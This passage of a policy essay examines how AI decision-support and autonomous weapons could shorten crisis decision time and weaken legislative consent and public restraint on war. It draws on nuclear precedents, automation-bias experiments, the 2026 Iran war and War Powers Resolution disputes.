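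Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, accepts that AI tools can seem to give commanders more time to deliberate, but argues that they also speed up war and so shorten the time available. Both effects can occur together. An early-warning system gives its owner more minutes to decide without taking any from the other side, while faster targeting leaves the opponent with fewer. States that want more time for decisions therefore have more reason to share early-warning technology with a rival than targeting technology.

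AI might also improve the decision itself. Wheeler and Holmes hope it will help leaders recognize an adversary's fear. They call this ability "security dilemma sensibility", and it also requires leaders to see that their own conduct may have helped cause the fear. They suggest AI could help by finding patterns in historical and current data that human analysts overlook. In the strait, for example, it might show that the battery's crew had mistaken the frigate's turn for an attack run.

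Wheeler and Holmes rely on theory and thought experiments about the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet officials. These show that such advice is conceivable, but leave open whether an AI system could give it reliably. Wheeler and Holmes also warn that relying too much on data could displace the personal contact through which leaders build trust. Their proposal works best if people still control the other side's forces. If the neighbour has also delegated its response, the prime minister may correctly read its leaders' fear and still fail to predict its next strike.

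### Nuclear precedents for delegation

Nuclear-armed states were short of time to make launch decisions long before modern AI. Eisenhower authorized military officials to launch nuclear weapons in emergencies when they could not reach the president in time. This removed the time needed for communication but still left a person to judge the situation.

The Soviet Perimeter system, the "dead hand", left less to human judgment. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, the system did nothing until leaders activated it, which they would do during a nuclear crisis. If a command centre outside Moscow then stopped receiving communications from the Kremlin, a machine would check the atmosphere for signs of a nuclear attack. By some accounts, a few duty officers still had to give the final launch order.

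Perimeter may have given Soviet leaders more time. If retaliation no longer depended on their survival, they had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Johnson discusses a related idea from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who imagined a "little black box" that would launch automatically if an enemy crossed a known line. The more automatic the box, the less an enemy would gain by testing its owner's nerve. But once the box was running, its owner could not stop it after a mistake.

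Johnson reports a consensus among nuclear powers that the danger of an accidental nuclear war outweighs any benefit of automating retaliation. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, also opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions, although he wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts escalate. Both Cold War arrangements were meant for a nuclear attack, when no legislature could have met. So they are weak precedents for delegating a strike on a shore battery, where waiting fifty minutes would bring the cabinet into the decision.

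### When approval becomes a formality

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* treats the episode as one of three crises in which human judgment was wiser than the doctrine of the day, but cautions against assuming that people will always show such restraint.

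Petrov decided what to tell the people who had the authority to launch. An AI system that only gives advice would take over his job before it took over the leader's, so a promise that a human will always make the final decision would not protect the role that mattered that night. The Irregular Warfare Center asserts that all nine nuclear-armed states are deploying systems designed to shorten the time between detection and decision. This is hard to confirm because states keep so much about their warning systems secret.

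Other crews have trusted their machines too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents to human and machine failures, including automated identification errors and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The practice matters as much as the software, since an organization can train its members to defer to machines.

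The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is reliable. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Human control does not guarantee restraint, and more scepticism about machines would not have prevented these deaths.

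Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten pictures in which parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had gone through extensive testing, and whether its opinion was correct.

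Participants who received advice changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an algorithm, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 percent or so chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Harder pictures also made people more likely to change their answers. The results fit the theory that people with a little knowledge of AI defer to it most, but some of the advice was correct, so a changed answer did not necessarily reflect automation bias.

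*What is Human in Judgment?* distinguishes good deference to an algorithm from bad. In 2025, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds where the algorithm contradicted a participant's first answer, the cadets wrongly switched to its answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of these rounds.

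Those percentages understate the influence of bad advice because they include rounds in which the algorithm was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice, they estimated that a cadet had an 8 percent chance of following it and a member of the public an 18 percent chance, so most participants still resisted it.

Shereshevsky (2026) reports a similar result in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, from an experiment he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias.

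These experiments are strong evidence that people do not automatically approve whatever a machine recommends, but weaker evidence about how a prime minister would treat its advice in a sudden crisis. None of the participants was choosing whether to go to war, and the West Point cadets had no long experience with the adviser they were judging. Earlier research that Kahn and her co-authors cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate. A warning system that had worked for ten years could therefore be harder to doubt than an unfamiliar algorithm in a survey.

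The aircraft task also had only two possible answers, friendly or hostile. A government in a crisis has many options, and advice can influence its choice by leaving most of them out. Amoroso and colleagues draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that people tend to treat the information in front of them as all there is. This tendency could keep the prime minister from thinking of a diplomatic protest while choosing among three strike plans. Low rates of automation bias in a task with two answers do not rule out this kind of influence.

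Fear of blame can push a leader the same way. Amoroso and colleagues cite the argument that an operator who overrides an AI system will take the blame if things go wrong, while one who follows bad advice can blame the system. Suppose the prime minister rejects the recommended strike and a second missile kills thirty more sailors. An inquiry will find the rejected recommendation in the records. Fear of punishment by voters, which normally discourages a leader from risking soldiers' lives, could therefore encourage the strike. The same fear would favour restraint if the system had recommended waiting, so the effect depends on what the system tends to recommend.

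Leaders who fall into what Erskine calls misplaced responsibility may feel that they are no longer making the decision, even though they still sign the order. She calls a related danger "predicted permissibility", in which a system's output makes a difficult judgment about whether force is justified seem more certain than it is. The 70 percent estimate in the strait, for instance, is the chance of another launch. It does not show that killing people in the neighbouring barracks would be justified, but a minister under pressure might treat it as if it did.

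Erskine and Miller fear that leaders' roles in a nuclear crisis could "collapse into merely endorsing computer-generated outputs". They also note that a leader may receive several conflicting outputs, because each of the 18 US intelligence organizations may use its own systems. Conflicting advice could restore some of the debate that a single recommendation suppresses. It could also let a leader who already wants to fight pick the assessment that supports him.

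### AI in the Iran war

By 2026, militaries were using decision-support systems in several wars. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and make recommendations. The American equivalent, the Maven Smart System, helps identify targets. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a US Army corps using Maven with 20 people had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000 support staff.

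US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Kahn and her co-authors, citing Bloomberg, write that information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders now reached them in minutes, and that AI helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period.

Critics ask what human approval means at that pace. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike on a school in Minab. That is an outside expert's interpretation, and it does not establish whether AI helped select the school. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses told Congress in September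 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. By November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

Accounts of Israel's war in Gaza disagree about how quickly operators reviewed targets suggested by AI. Amoroso and colleagues rely on investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call, whose sources described a rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target from a system called Lavender, and another complained that superiors judged staff by the number of targets they produced. *What is Human in Judgment?* says early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are likely incorrect, and attributes the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders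 accepted. In both accounts, people in the chain of command set the standards. They did not have to review targets that quickly to respond to an incoming missile, so they could have allowed more time.

Choosing targets during a war is a separate decision from starting one. Mascaro (2026) reported in *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran without approval* that President Trump ordered the attack without approval from Congress. Maven's speed in finding targets is not evidence that software made that decision. Erskine and Miller acknowledge that they are speculating when they expect AI to play a growing role in decisions to go to war, although contractors have reportedly tested systems that predict an adversary's attacks.

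Fast targeting can still lead to escalation once a war has begun. Shereshevsky, drawing on work with Yuval Shany, points out that the law of war permits armies to attack lawful targets but does not require them to attack every one. In the past, armies often left some alone because they could not find or strike them all. That limit weakens if a process that once identified 100 lawful targets a year can identify 50 a day. A government could end up using far more force through thousands of separate approvals, without any minister proposing to escalate.

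Fast targeting could also affect the original decision to fight. A leader who expects to destroy thousands of targets in the opening days may expect a shorter war with smaller losses, which makes an attack more attractive in Jackson and Morelli's model. This influence begins before the first shot, when leaders may still have weeks to decide and a legislature has time to question the forecast.

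## Consent of the legislature

Legislative consent is the agreement of a parliament or congress to the use of force. A legislature can restrain a leader only if the leader needs something from it, and when leaders need its consent varies by country. Some constitutions require a vote before the fighting starts. In other systems the legislature can order the leader to end a war that has already begun. Nearly all legislatures also control public money, which a long war requires. AI would affect these powers differently, because a machine's speed matters a great deal before the first strike but much less in the months afterwards.

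Prior consent is the strongest of these powers, because it lets opponents of a war block it with the fewest votes. The table applies different rules to the US Congress, assuming that all 100 senators and 435 representatives vote and nobody uses delaying tactics.

| Power | Votes that opponents of the war need |
|---|---|
| Refusing consent beforehand | 51 senators or 218 representatives |
| Ending a war by a resolution the president cannot veto | 51 senators and 218 representatives |
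| Ending a war by a law the president vetoes | 67 senators and 290 representatives |
| Refusing new money | 51 senators or 218 representatives |

If a war needed prior consent, 51 senators could prevent it. Once a war has begun, overriding a president's veto requires 67, so the president can continue the war with the support of only 34.

Members may also vote differently once troops are fighting. Deeks describes sending troops as a "one-way ratchet", because legislators who vote to bring them home risk looking weak or unpatriotic. The same fear affects votes on funding. She cites an American court which recognized that members who opposed the Vietnam War might still vote to fund it, to avoid abandoning the soldiers already there.

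### The War Powers Resolution

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. In 1973, after the war in Vietnam had grown far beyond what many members thought they had approved, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto.

The law requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. If there is no declaration of war, the president must then report to both chambers within 48 hours, explaining the reasons, the legal authority and the expected scope and duration of the fighting. The president must stop using the forces 60 days after sending the report, or 60 days after it was due if none was sent, unless Congress has declared war, authorized the operation or extended the deadline, or cannot meet because of an attack on the United States. The president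 may take up to 30 more days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely. Congress can also order the forces out earlier by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign.

On paper, a war therefore ends after 60 days if Congress does nothing, but presidents have found ways around the limit. In 1999 the United States and its NATO allies bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over Kosovo. As *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* (2018) recounts, Justice Department lawyers argued that Congress had authorized the campaign by paying for it, although the War Powers Resolution was meant to rule out that inference. Representative Tom Campbell and other members sued President Clinton, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case for lack of standing.

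The concurrent resolution lost most of its force in 1983. In *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot take legally binding action of this kind without giving the president a chance to veto it. Most lawyers infer that a concurrent resolution against a war only expresses an opinion. Some disagree, arguing that if the president never had authority for the war, Congress is not taking any power away. Congress can avoid the dispute by passing a joint resolution, which is binding but can be vetoed. President Trump vetoed two of these in his first term, one on American support for Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen and one on hostilities against Iran, and Congress failed to override either veto.

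### Countries that vote first

Many parliaments have a stronger legal position than Congress. Deeks, relying largely on a 2005 survey, lists the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden as countries that formally require parliamentary approval before troops go abroad. Most such systems let the government act alone in an emergency.

A parliament can keep some power over deployments even if the government may act first in an emergency. The German government may send forces without a vote when danger is imminent, but it must then promptly ask the Bundestag for approval and end the deployment if the Bundestag refuses. The French government has more freedom. It must inform the National Assembly within three days of intervening abroad, but it needs the Assembly's authorization only if the intervention lasts longer than four months. British governments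 can legally send forces without any vote, but in 2011 the government acknowledged a convention that the House of Commons should be able to debate a deployment in advance, except in an emergency.

Parliaments have sometimes used these powers against their own governments. On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament voted on whether to let about 62,000 American troops use Turkey to open a northern front against Iraq. The governing party held roughly two-thirds of the seats, and 264 members voted for the motion and 250 against. But 19 abstained, and the constitution required a majority of everyone present, so the motion failed by three votes. The United States still invaded Iraq, but from the south.

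In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, Britain's House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against a government motion supporting military action in principle. Prime Minister David Cameron accepted the result, although no law obliged him to. Two days later President Obama announced that he would ask Congress for approval. Congress had not decided when the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. The British vote probably contributed to that delay, but Obama also had his own doubts. In 2018 a later British government joined limited air strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites without consulting Parliament first. Deeks infers that governments will follow the convention of consulting Parliament only for planned, offensive deployments.

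These defeats are unusual because the government in a parliamentary system normally has a majority, and its own members rarely want to bring it down. A government that expects to lose may not ask for a vote, so voting records won't show all of the restraint.

Comparisons between countries give mixed results. Sandra Dieterich, Hartwig Hummel and Stefan Marschall studied 25 European countries and found that those whose parliaments had strong war powers tended to take less part in the 2003 Iraq war. Wolfgang Wagner later examined several interventions, from Kosovo to the campaign against Islamic State, and found much less support for a general effect. The Iraq war was exceptionally controversial in Europe, so a parliamentary veto may matter mainly when many members already oppose a war. The Turkish and British votes also suggest this.

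In the United States, Congress seems to influence presidents even when it holds no vote. Using quarterly data from 1945 to 2000, William Howell and Jon Pevehouse (2005) found that presidents began major uses of force more often when their party was stronger in Congress. In their 2007 book *While Dangers Gather*, they also found that presidents facing a stronger opposition responded to foreign crises less often and more slowly. A president who expects hostile hearings and arguments over funding has a reason to hesitate even if no one has introduced a resolution.

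This evidence comes from one country where party control of Congress changed only a few times in the period, so other differences between those years could explain part of the pattern. Howell and Pevehouse also found that Congress had no influence on minor uses of force. AI systems would probably begin with small actions, such as a single missile strike or cyberattack, and delegating those may do little to reduce Congress's influence.

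### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 without a prior vote in Congress. Lack of time cannot explain the missing vote, since the two governments chose the date. Republicans controlled both chambers, and Howell and Pevehouse's findings suggest that a Republican president would face the least resistance from such a Congress.

Trump's report to Congress was due by 2 March, so the 60-day limit expired around 1 May. Congress had not authorized the war by then. According to Scripps News' *House approves war powers resolution, seeking end of US hostilities against Iran* (2026), the House voted on 3 June to halt the military action. The Senate adopted the same concurrent resolution on 23 June. It was the first concurrent resolution ordering an end to hostilities to pass both chambers since the War Powers Resolution created the procedure in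 1973.

Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026) reports that the resolution passed narrowly, by 215 to 208 in the House and 50 to 48 in the Senate, where four Republicans supported it and two were absent. The Senate vote was the chamber's tenth on the subject since the war began, and it came during a 60-day ceasefire, when senators could oppose the war without ordering troops to stop in the middle of a battle.

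Most observers considered the resolution nonbinding because it was concurrent, and it did not keep the war from resuming. In July the peace talks broke down, and Trump informed Congress that he had restarted the war. In *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, Finucane and Bridgeman (2026) accused him of defying Congress and called for firmer action.

On 23 July the House voted 214 to 208 for another resolution to end the war, but the Senate rejected a joint resolution 49 to 47. According to CNBC's *Congress splits on war powers resolutions* (2026), Republican senator John Kennedy argued that forcing the president to withdraw "in the middle of this" would damage American credibility. His argument illustrates the ratchet that Deeks describes and would have been harder to make a month earlier, during the ceasefire.

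The restart also exposed a gap in the law, which does not specify whether the 60-day count begins again when fighting stops and resumes. By November this no longer mattered much, because even a new count from July, with the extra 30 days for withdrawal, would have run out by late October.

The Senate came closer in September, when a resolution failed 49 to 50. DeCamp (2026) points out in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* that one Democrat was absent. If she had voted for it, Vice President JD Vance could have broken the tie against the resolution, as he had with one on Venezuela.

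Trump's party then lost heavily in the November elections, and Trump acknowledged that unhappiness about the war had contributed. The House had already passed a concurrent resolution to withdraw American forces, but on 19 November the Senate, whose new members had not yet taken their seats, still rejected it. Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026) records that three Republicans voted for the resolution, one fewer than in September.

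Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. In *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, Anderson (2026) expects them to lack the votes to override a veto. They will also need Republican help to overcome a Senate filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills. He therefore argues that they must wait for legislation that gives them leverage over Trump's willingness to use his veto.

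Money may offer that leverage, because the president cannot veto a refusal to spend. *Explainer-Can a new US Congress mean an end to the Iran war?* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that Trump has asked for an extra $67 billion for the war, on top of an increase in the defence budget from about $950 billion to $1.5 trillion. The law that funds the government expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats have proposed cutting off money for the war before the new Congress meets. Congress used this power in 1973, when it prohibited spending on combat in Indochina after 15 August, but by then American ground troops had already left Vietnam. Refusing to fund a war while troops are under fire is politically much harder, and a dispute over the whole budget can shut down much of the government.

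The Iran war is strong evidence that a legislature can fail to end a war even when majorities in both chambers want to. It is weaker evidence against prior consent as a constraint, since Trump never asked for a vote. Opposition in Congress may also have affected the ceasefire or the scale of the attacks, but we cannot tell from this case how the war would have gone without it.

### When fighting does not count as hostilities

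The War Powers Resolution limits "hostilities" but does not define the term. The House committee that worked on the law in 1973 said it chose the word because it was broader than "armed conflict". The committee thought the word could include a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired but there was a clear danger of fighting. Later administrations have read the word much more narrowly.

In March 2011 the United States joined an air campaign in Libya. President Obama reported to Congress on 21 March, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on hostilities without congressional authorization expired on 20 May, but the campaign continued until October. His administration argued to Congress that the limit did not apply because the operation involved no ground troops and no "sustained fighting or active exchanges of fire with hostile forces". Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser,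 told senators that the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. He relied on all four together and did not claim that air strikes could never be hostilities.

Drones made the argument easier to make. According to *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors*, drones carried out 145 strikes in Libya, almost half the American total, while crewed planes moved into a supporting role. The chapter also notes that official casualty figures omit contractors, so replacing soldiers with contractors makes an operation look safer than it is.

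Government lawyers separately argued that the Constitution requires the president to get Congress's prior approval only for a "war," which normally means long and substantial fighting that exposes American troops to significant risk. A president can use this argument to start an operation without Congress, and the argument about hostilities to avoid the deadline for ending it.

The second Trump administration took the argument about hostilities further. In September 2025 American forces began attacking boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the Pacific. By early November, as the 60-day limit approached, the strikes had killed more than 60 people. The Washington Post reported at the time that T. Elliot Gaiser, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, had told lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. An administration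 official said that drones launched from ships carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans.

Koh had relied on several limits together, whereas the defence of the boat strikes depended mainly on the safety of American personnel. If that is enough, a president could bomb a country for years without triggering the 60-day limit, provided that the people under attack could not hit back, however many of them were killed.

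This comes mainly from automating the forces rather than from delegating the decisions, since it would happen even if a president personally ordered every drone strike. In the strait, eleven sailors have died, so no lawyer could plausibly deny that there are hostilities. If the frigate had carried no crew, the government could argue that it had lost only equipment and that a retaliatory missile strike put none of its people at risk.

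AI advice could support the constitutional argument too. The executive branch's test is based on the "anticipated nature, scope, and duration" of an operation, and *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* examines how well this test suits a conflict between major powers. Because the test depends on a forecast, the president's lawyers can cite a decision-support system's prediction of a two-day operation with no American deaths as a reason not to ask Congress. The opponent may then escalate and prove the forecast wrong, but Congress would be voting on a war already under way.

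Cyberattacks fit these legal tests even less well. In a Hoover Institution essay, the legal scholar Matthew Waxman questions the habit of treating every cyberattack as a matter of war powers. Deeks quotes his observation that if danger to American lives is the reason for strong legislative checks, cyberattacks "would barely register at all".

### How autonomous systems could leave legislators out

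Deeks built her argument about autonomous weapons around cyber operations because she expected states to adopt autonomy there early. Besides flawed software and corrupted data, she considers two ways such a system could start a conflict that no government had chosen. Attackers often route operations through computers in other countries, so a system that strikes back automatically could damage an uninvolved state, which might then retaliate. A third country could also deliberately provoke a clash between two rivals' systems. In either case, legislators might not learn of the conflict until after several rounds of attack and response.

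American law requires the military to notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations. As Deeks notes, a conflict between autonomous systems could escalate a long way in that time. After being notified, the committees could still ask questions before the fighting spread to ships and aircraft, but only if the military understood what its system had done.

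Legislators may also know too little about these systems before anyone uses them. Budgets do not always describe individual weapons in detail, and Congress struggled for months to obtain a classified policy on how the executive approves offensive cyber operations. Many parliaments have fewer resources than Congress. The Hungarian parliament's defence committee, for example, had a budget of €4,000 in 2004.

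Reconstructing a cyber conflict afterwards would be difficult too, since there is no battlefield for journalists to visit. In *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), an interview about Deeks's book of the same name, she describes opaque AI systems as black boxes inside a larger black box, the secrecy that already surrounds national security. When a cabinet secretary gives Congress an unconvincing answer, members can keep asking questions until they get closer to the truth. Deeks doubts they could do the same with an AI system, which might produce a plausible explanation unrelated to how it reached its decision.

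Legislatures can consent to some automated responses in advance. In 2018 Congress authorized proportionate cyber operations in response to sustained campaigns of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The president and the defence secretary must first determine that one of those countries is responsible. Deeks points out that this condition would make it hard to use the law to authorize an autonomous system that could not recognize attacks from the four countries. Even in very fast operations, a legislature can therefore decide beforehand which opponents a system may attack, but it cannot judge the particular attack or consider whether a diplomatic agreement is about to end the dispute.

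Autonomy could also change who has influence inside the government. Diplomats and government lawyers often object to military plans because of their effects on allies or their doubtful legality. Deeks warns that autonomous cyber tools could shift influence from foreign and justice ministries to defence ministries, whose staff build and operate the systems. Within each ministry, programmers could gain influence and lawyers could lose it. If elites do much of the restraining, as Elizabeth Saunders argues, this shift matters as much as the loss of a parliamentary vote.

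But Deeks also describes how the opposite could happen. Programmers have to write down the conditions for an attack before a crisis, which gives the foreign ministry time to examine them. In an ordinary naval clash, the foreign minister might hear about a captain's decision only after the shooting. If the navy had to agree its software's rules with other ministries in advance, the minister could object before any shooting began. Autonomy might therefore give civilians more influence over the general rules but less over each use of force. Which effect is larger would depend on whether the defence ministry had to share the rules before deploying the system.

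### Can a president delegate the start of a war to a machine?

Like Eisenhower, recent presidents have delegated decisions about force. UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor* reports that they have let the military launch offensive cyber operations without presidential approval. Deeks asks whether a state that lets an autonomous system start using force has made a similar delegation to a machine. Her example is a cyber system that responds to an attack on a military base by setting off software it had planted in the attacker's networks, causing physical damage.

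It is unclear under US law whether the president may delegate escalation decisions to an AI system. A federal statute lets the president delegate functions to department heads and Senate-confirmed officials, and an AI system is neither. But the statute does not limit any other power the president may have to delegate. The government could also argue that no delegation takes place, because the president makes the decision by approving the rules and the system only carries it out.

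That argument is reasonable for a narrow preset rule, such as intercepting missiles aimed at a ship. It is much weaker if the system has a broad goal and chooses its own targets, such as the inland command post in the clash at sea. Approving the software hardly amounts to deciding on a strike that the president did not foresee.

Congress would struggle to object to delegations it does not know about. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* finds that neither Congress nor even the president always knows of every existing delegation. It adds that delegating below the level of the defence secretary moves control over war from civilians to military officers. If a decision were delegated to an AI system, legislators might not be able to tell whether the president, the commander who switched the system on or the team that wrote its rules had made it.

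### Legislatures lost power long before AI

Critics can reply that legislatures have already lost much of their control over war. President Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without a vote in Congress, and presidents went to war without one in 2011 and 2026. Deeks acknowledges that executives already use force without consulting their legislatures when they perceive an imminent threat.

Legislatures have sometimes avoided the decision as well. During the Kosovo campaign, the House of Representatives rejected a declaration of war by 427 to 2, tied 213 to 213 on authorizing the air strikes, and refused to order a withdrawal. Congress then approved $12.9 billion for the campaign. Many members apparently did not want responsibility for starting or stopping it. Slowing down military machines would not remove that reluctance, because their speed did not cause it.

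But the objection overstates how far Congress had lost control over large wars. *Delegating War Powers* (2024) points out that every major American war of the previous sixty years rested on authority that Congress had given the president. Presidents sometimes stretched that authority, as when the Obama administration used a 2001 law against al-Qaeda to justify fighting Islamic State, which was itself at war with al-Qaeda's forces in Syria. Even so, they acted without congressional approval mainly in smaller operations. The 2026 war with Iran departs from that pattern.

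The objection also applies mostly to the United States. A German chancellor who ignored the Bundestag would be openly breaking the law. But an autonomous system could respond to a sudden attack under the emergency exception before anyone knew there was a decision to make, so the chancellor might never have to choose whether to ignore the Bundestag. Delegation therefore threatens parliaments that have a real vote before force is used more than it threatens Congress, which already had less control over the first strike.

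In the strait, parliament would keep its power of prior consent if the system only advised the prime minister or prepared the options, and if a larger campaign still needed a vote. But members would have to judge evidence produced by a machine. In 2013 British members of parliament could read a summary of the intelligence on the Syrian chemical attack, and many remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons ten years earlier. If the government's case depended on a 70 percent estimate that its own analysts could not explain, members would find it harder to decide whether to believe the government.

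Parliament could still vote on preset rules if the government disclosed them, but if the system acted on its own judgment, the first vote would come after the strike. A parliament with powers like the Bundestag's could refuse approval the next day and make the government stop, but the neighbouring state could keep fighting, and members would be voting while their country's ships were under fire. A legislature that had to override a veto would probably fail to end the war even if most members opposed the war.

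Of the legislature's powers, control over funding is the least affected by whether a person or an AI system makes the first decision to use force. The missiles cost the same either way, and the government must eventually ask the legislature for more money. This restrains long wars much better than short ones, because a navy with full magazines can fight for weeks before the government needs another vote.

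## Public opinion and casualties

Voters can remove a leader who starts a war, though they cannot block the war or cut off its funding. A leader who expects to lose office over a costly or failed war has a reason to avoid one. This restraint depends on voters noticing the losses and blaming the leader for them, and on the leader foreseeing this when deciding whether to fight.

### How opinion changes during a war

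Before a war, many people have not thought much about it, and their answers to pollsters depend heavily on the question. In American and Israeli surveys, people supported military action much more when asked about it alone than when also offered diplomacy as an alternative. In some cases the majority switched sides. A poll that asks only whether to strike a shore battery could therefore make a strike look far more popular than it is.

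When fighting starts, the public often rallies behind its leader. President George W. Bush's approval rating in Gallup polls rose from 51 percent just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90 percent less than two weeks later. Such support can fade long before voters punish the leader or his party. Most Americans backed the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, but by 2006 most considered it a mistake. Voters re-elected Bush in 2004, and his party did not lose control of Congress until the 2006 elections.

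It is hard to measure how much casualties hurt leaders, because leaders tend to start wars they expect voters to tolerate. *War and Politics* (2019) avoids this problem by studying a war the government did not choose. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel, and more than 2,200 Israeli soldiers died in three weeks. Prime Minister Golda Meir's popularity was over 19 percentage points lower in surveys after the war than before it, and support for her party was over 10 points lower. The party still came first in the election that December, but Meir resigned the following April. Voters may have been punishing the failure to foresee the attack as much as the deaths.

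Opinion can also turn against a war without ending it. In an Israel Democracy Institute *Israel at War* survey taken shortly before the second anniversary of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, 66 percent of Israelis said it was time to end the war in Gaza, up from 53 percent a year earlier. The reason they gave most often was the danger to the hostages, which a count of dead soldiers would not include.

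### Whether leaders respond

It is hard to tell from historical records whether public opinion influences leaders, because leaders also try to shape it. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, therefore ran an experiment on current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. They found contact details for 288 members, and 87 took part. About three-quarters of the participants had left parliament, and 43 percent had been ministers or deputy ministers.

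The participants read about an invented crisis in which ten armed terrorists came out of a tunnel near the Lebanese border, planning to take hostages. Some escaped back into Lebanon after wounding several soldiers, and the security establishment disagreed about whether to attack their bases. According to the *Supplementary Information* to the article, members read in one version that more than 75 percent of voters wanted an attack, and in the other that more than 75 percent opposed one. In both versions, citizens were demonstrating and writing to their representatives, and everything else about the crisis was the same.

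Members were more willing to use force when the public supported it. They also expected a government that defied public opinion to suffer serious political damage. The researchers had asked them how likely such a government was to drop in the polls, lose seats, fall, or struggle to win support for its other policies.

Leaders might also reflect public opinion because voters choose candidates who share their views. To test this, Tomz and colleagues showed Israeli and American citizens pairs of imaginary parties or candidates with randomly varied policies and backgrounds. Security policy affected people's choices as much as economic or religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience.

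This is good evidence that elected politicians pay attention to opinion on the use of force, although a member answering an anonymous questionnaire risks nothing by going against the voters. It does not show that opinion always restrains them, because the same responsiveness also pushes a government towards a popular attack. Opinion in the scenario had time to form, with extensive media coverage, polls and street protests. In the strait, none of this could happen in the fifty minutes before the cabinet meets.

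### What turns voters against a war

Researchers disagree about why support for a war falls, and the answer affects how much difference using robots would make. John Mueller, who studied American opinion on Korea and Vietnam, argued in 1973 that support drops as casualties rise. He found that it falls by about 15 percentage points each time total casualties increase tenfold, so people react to small losses early in a war but later only to large ones. An increase from 100 casualties to 1,000 reduces support as much as an increase from 1,000 to 10,000.

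If Mueller's curve holds, using machines to halve a country's casualties would reduce the loss of public support by less than 5 percentage points, while cutting casualties by nine-tenths would reduce it by 15. Partly automated forces would therefore do little to protect a leader from voters, but almost fully automated ones could do a great deal. However, because total casualties and the length of a war both increase as it goes on, the curve cannot easily separate anger at the deaths from impatience with a long war.

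Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler put more weight on expected success. They argued that the public will accept considerable losses if it thinks its side will win, but that even minor losses reduce support if victory seems unlikely. Bruce Jentleson stressed the war's purpose instead, and found that Americans will accept losses for a cause they consider just.

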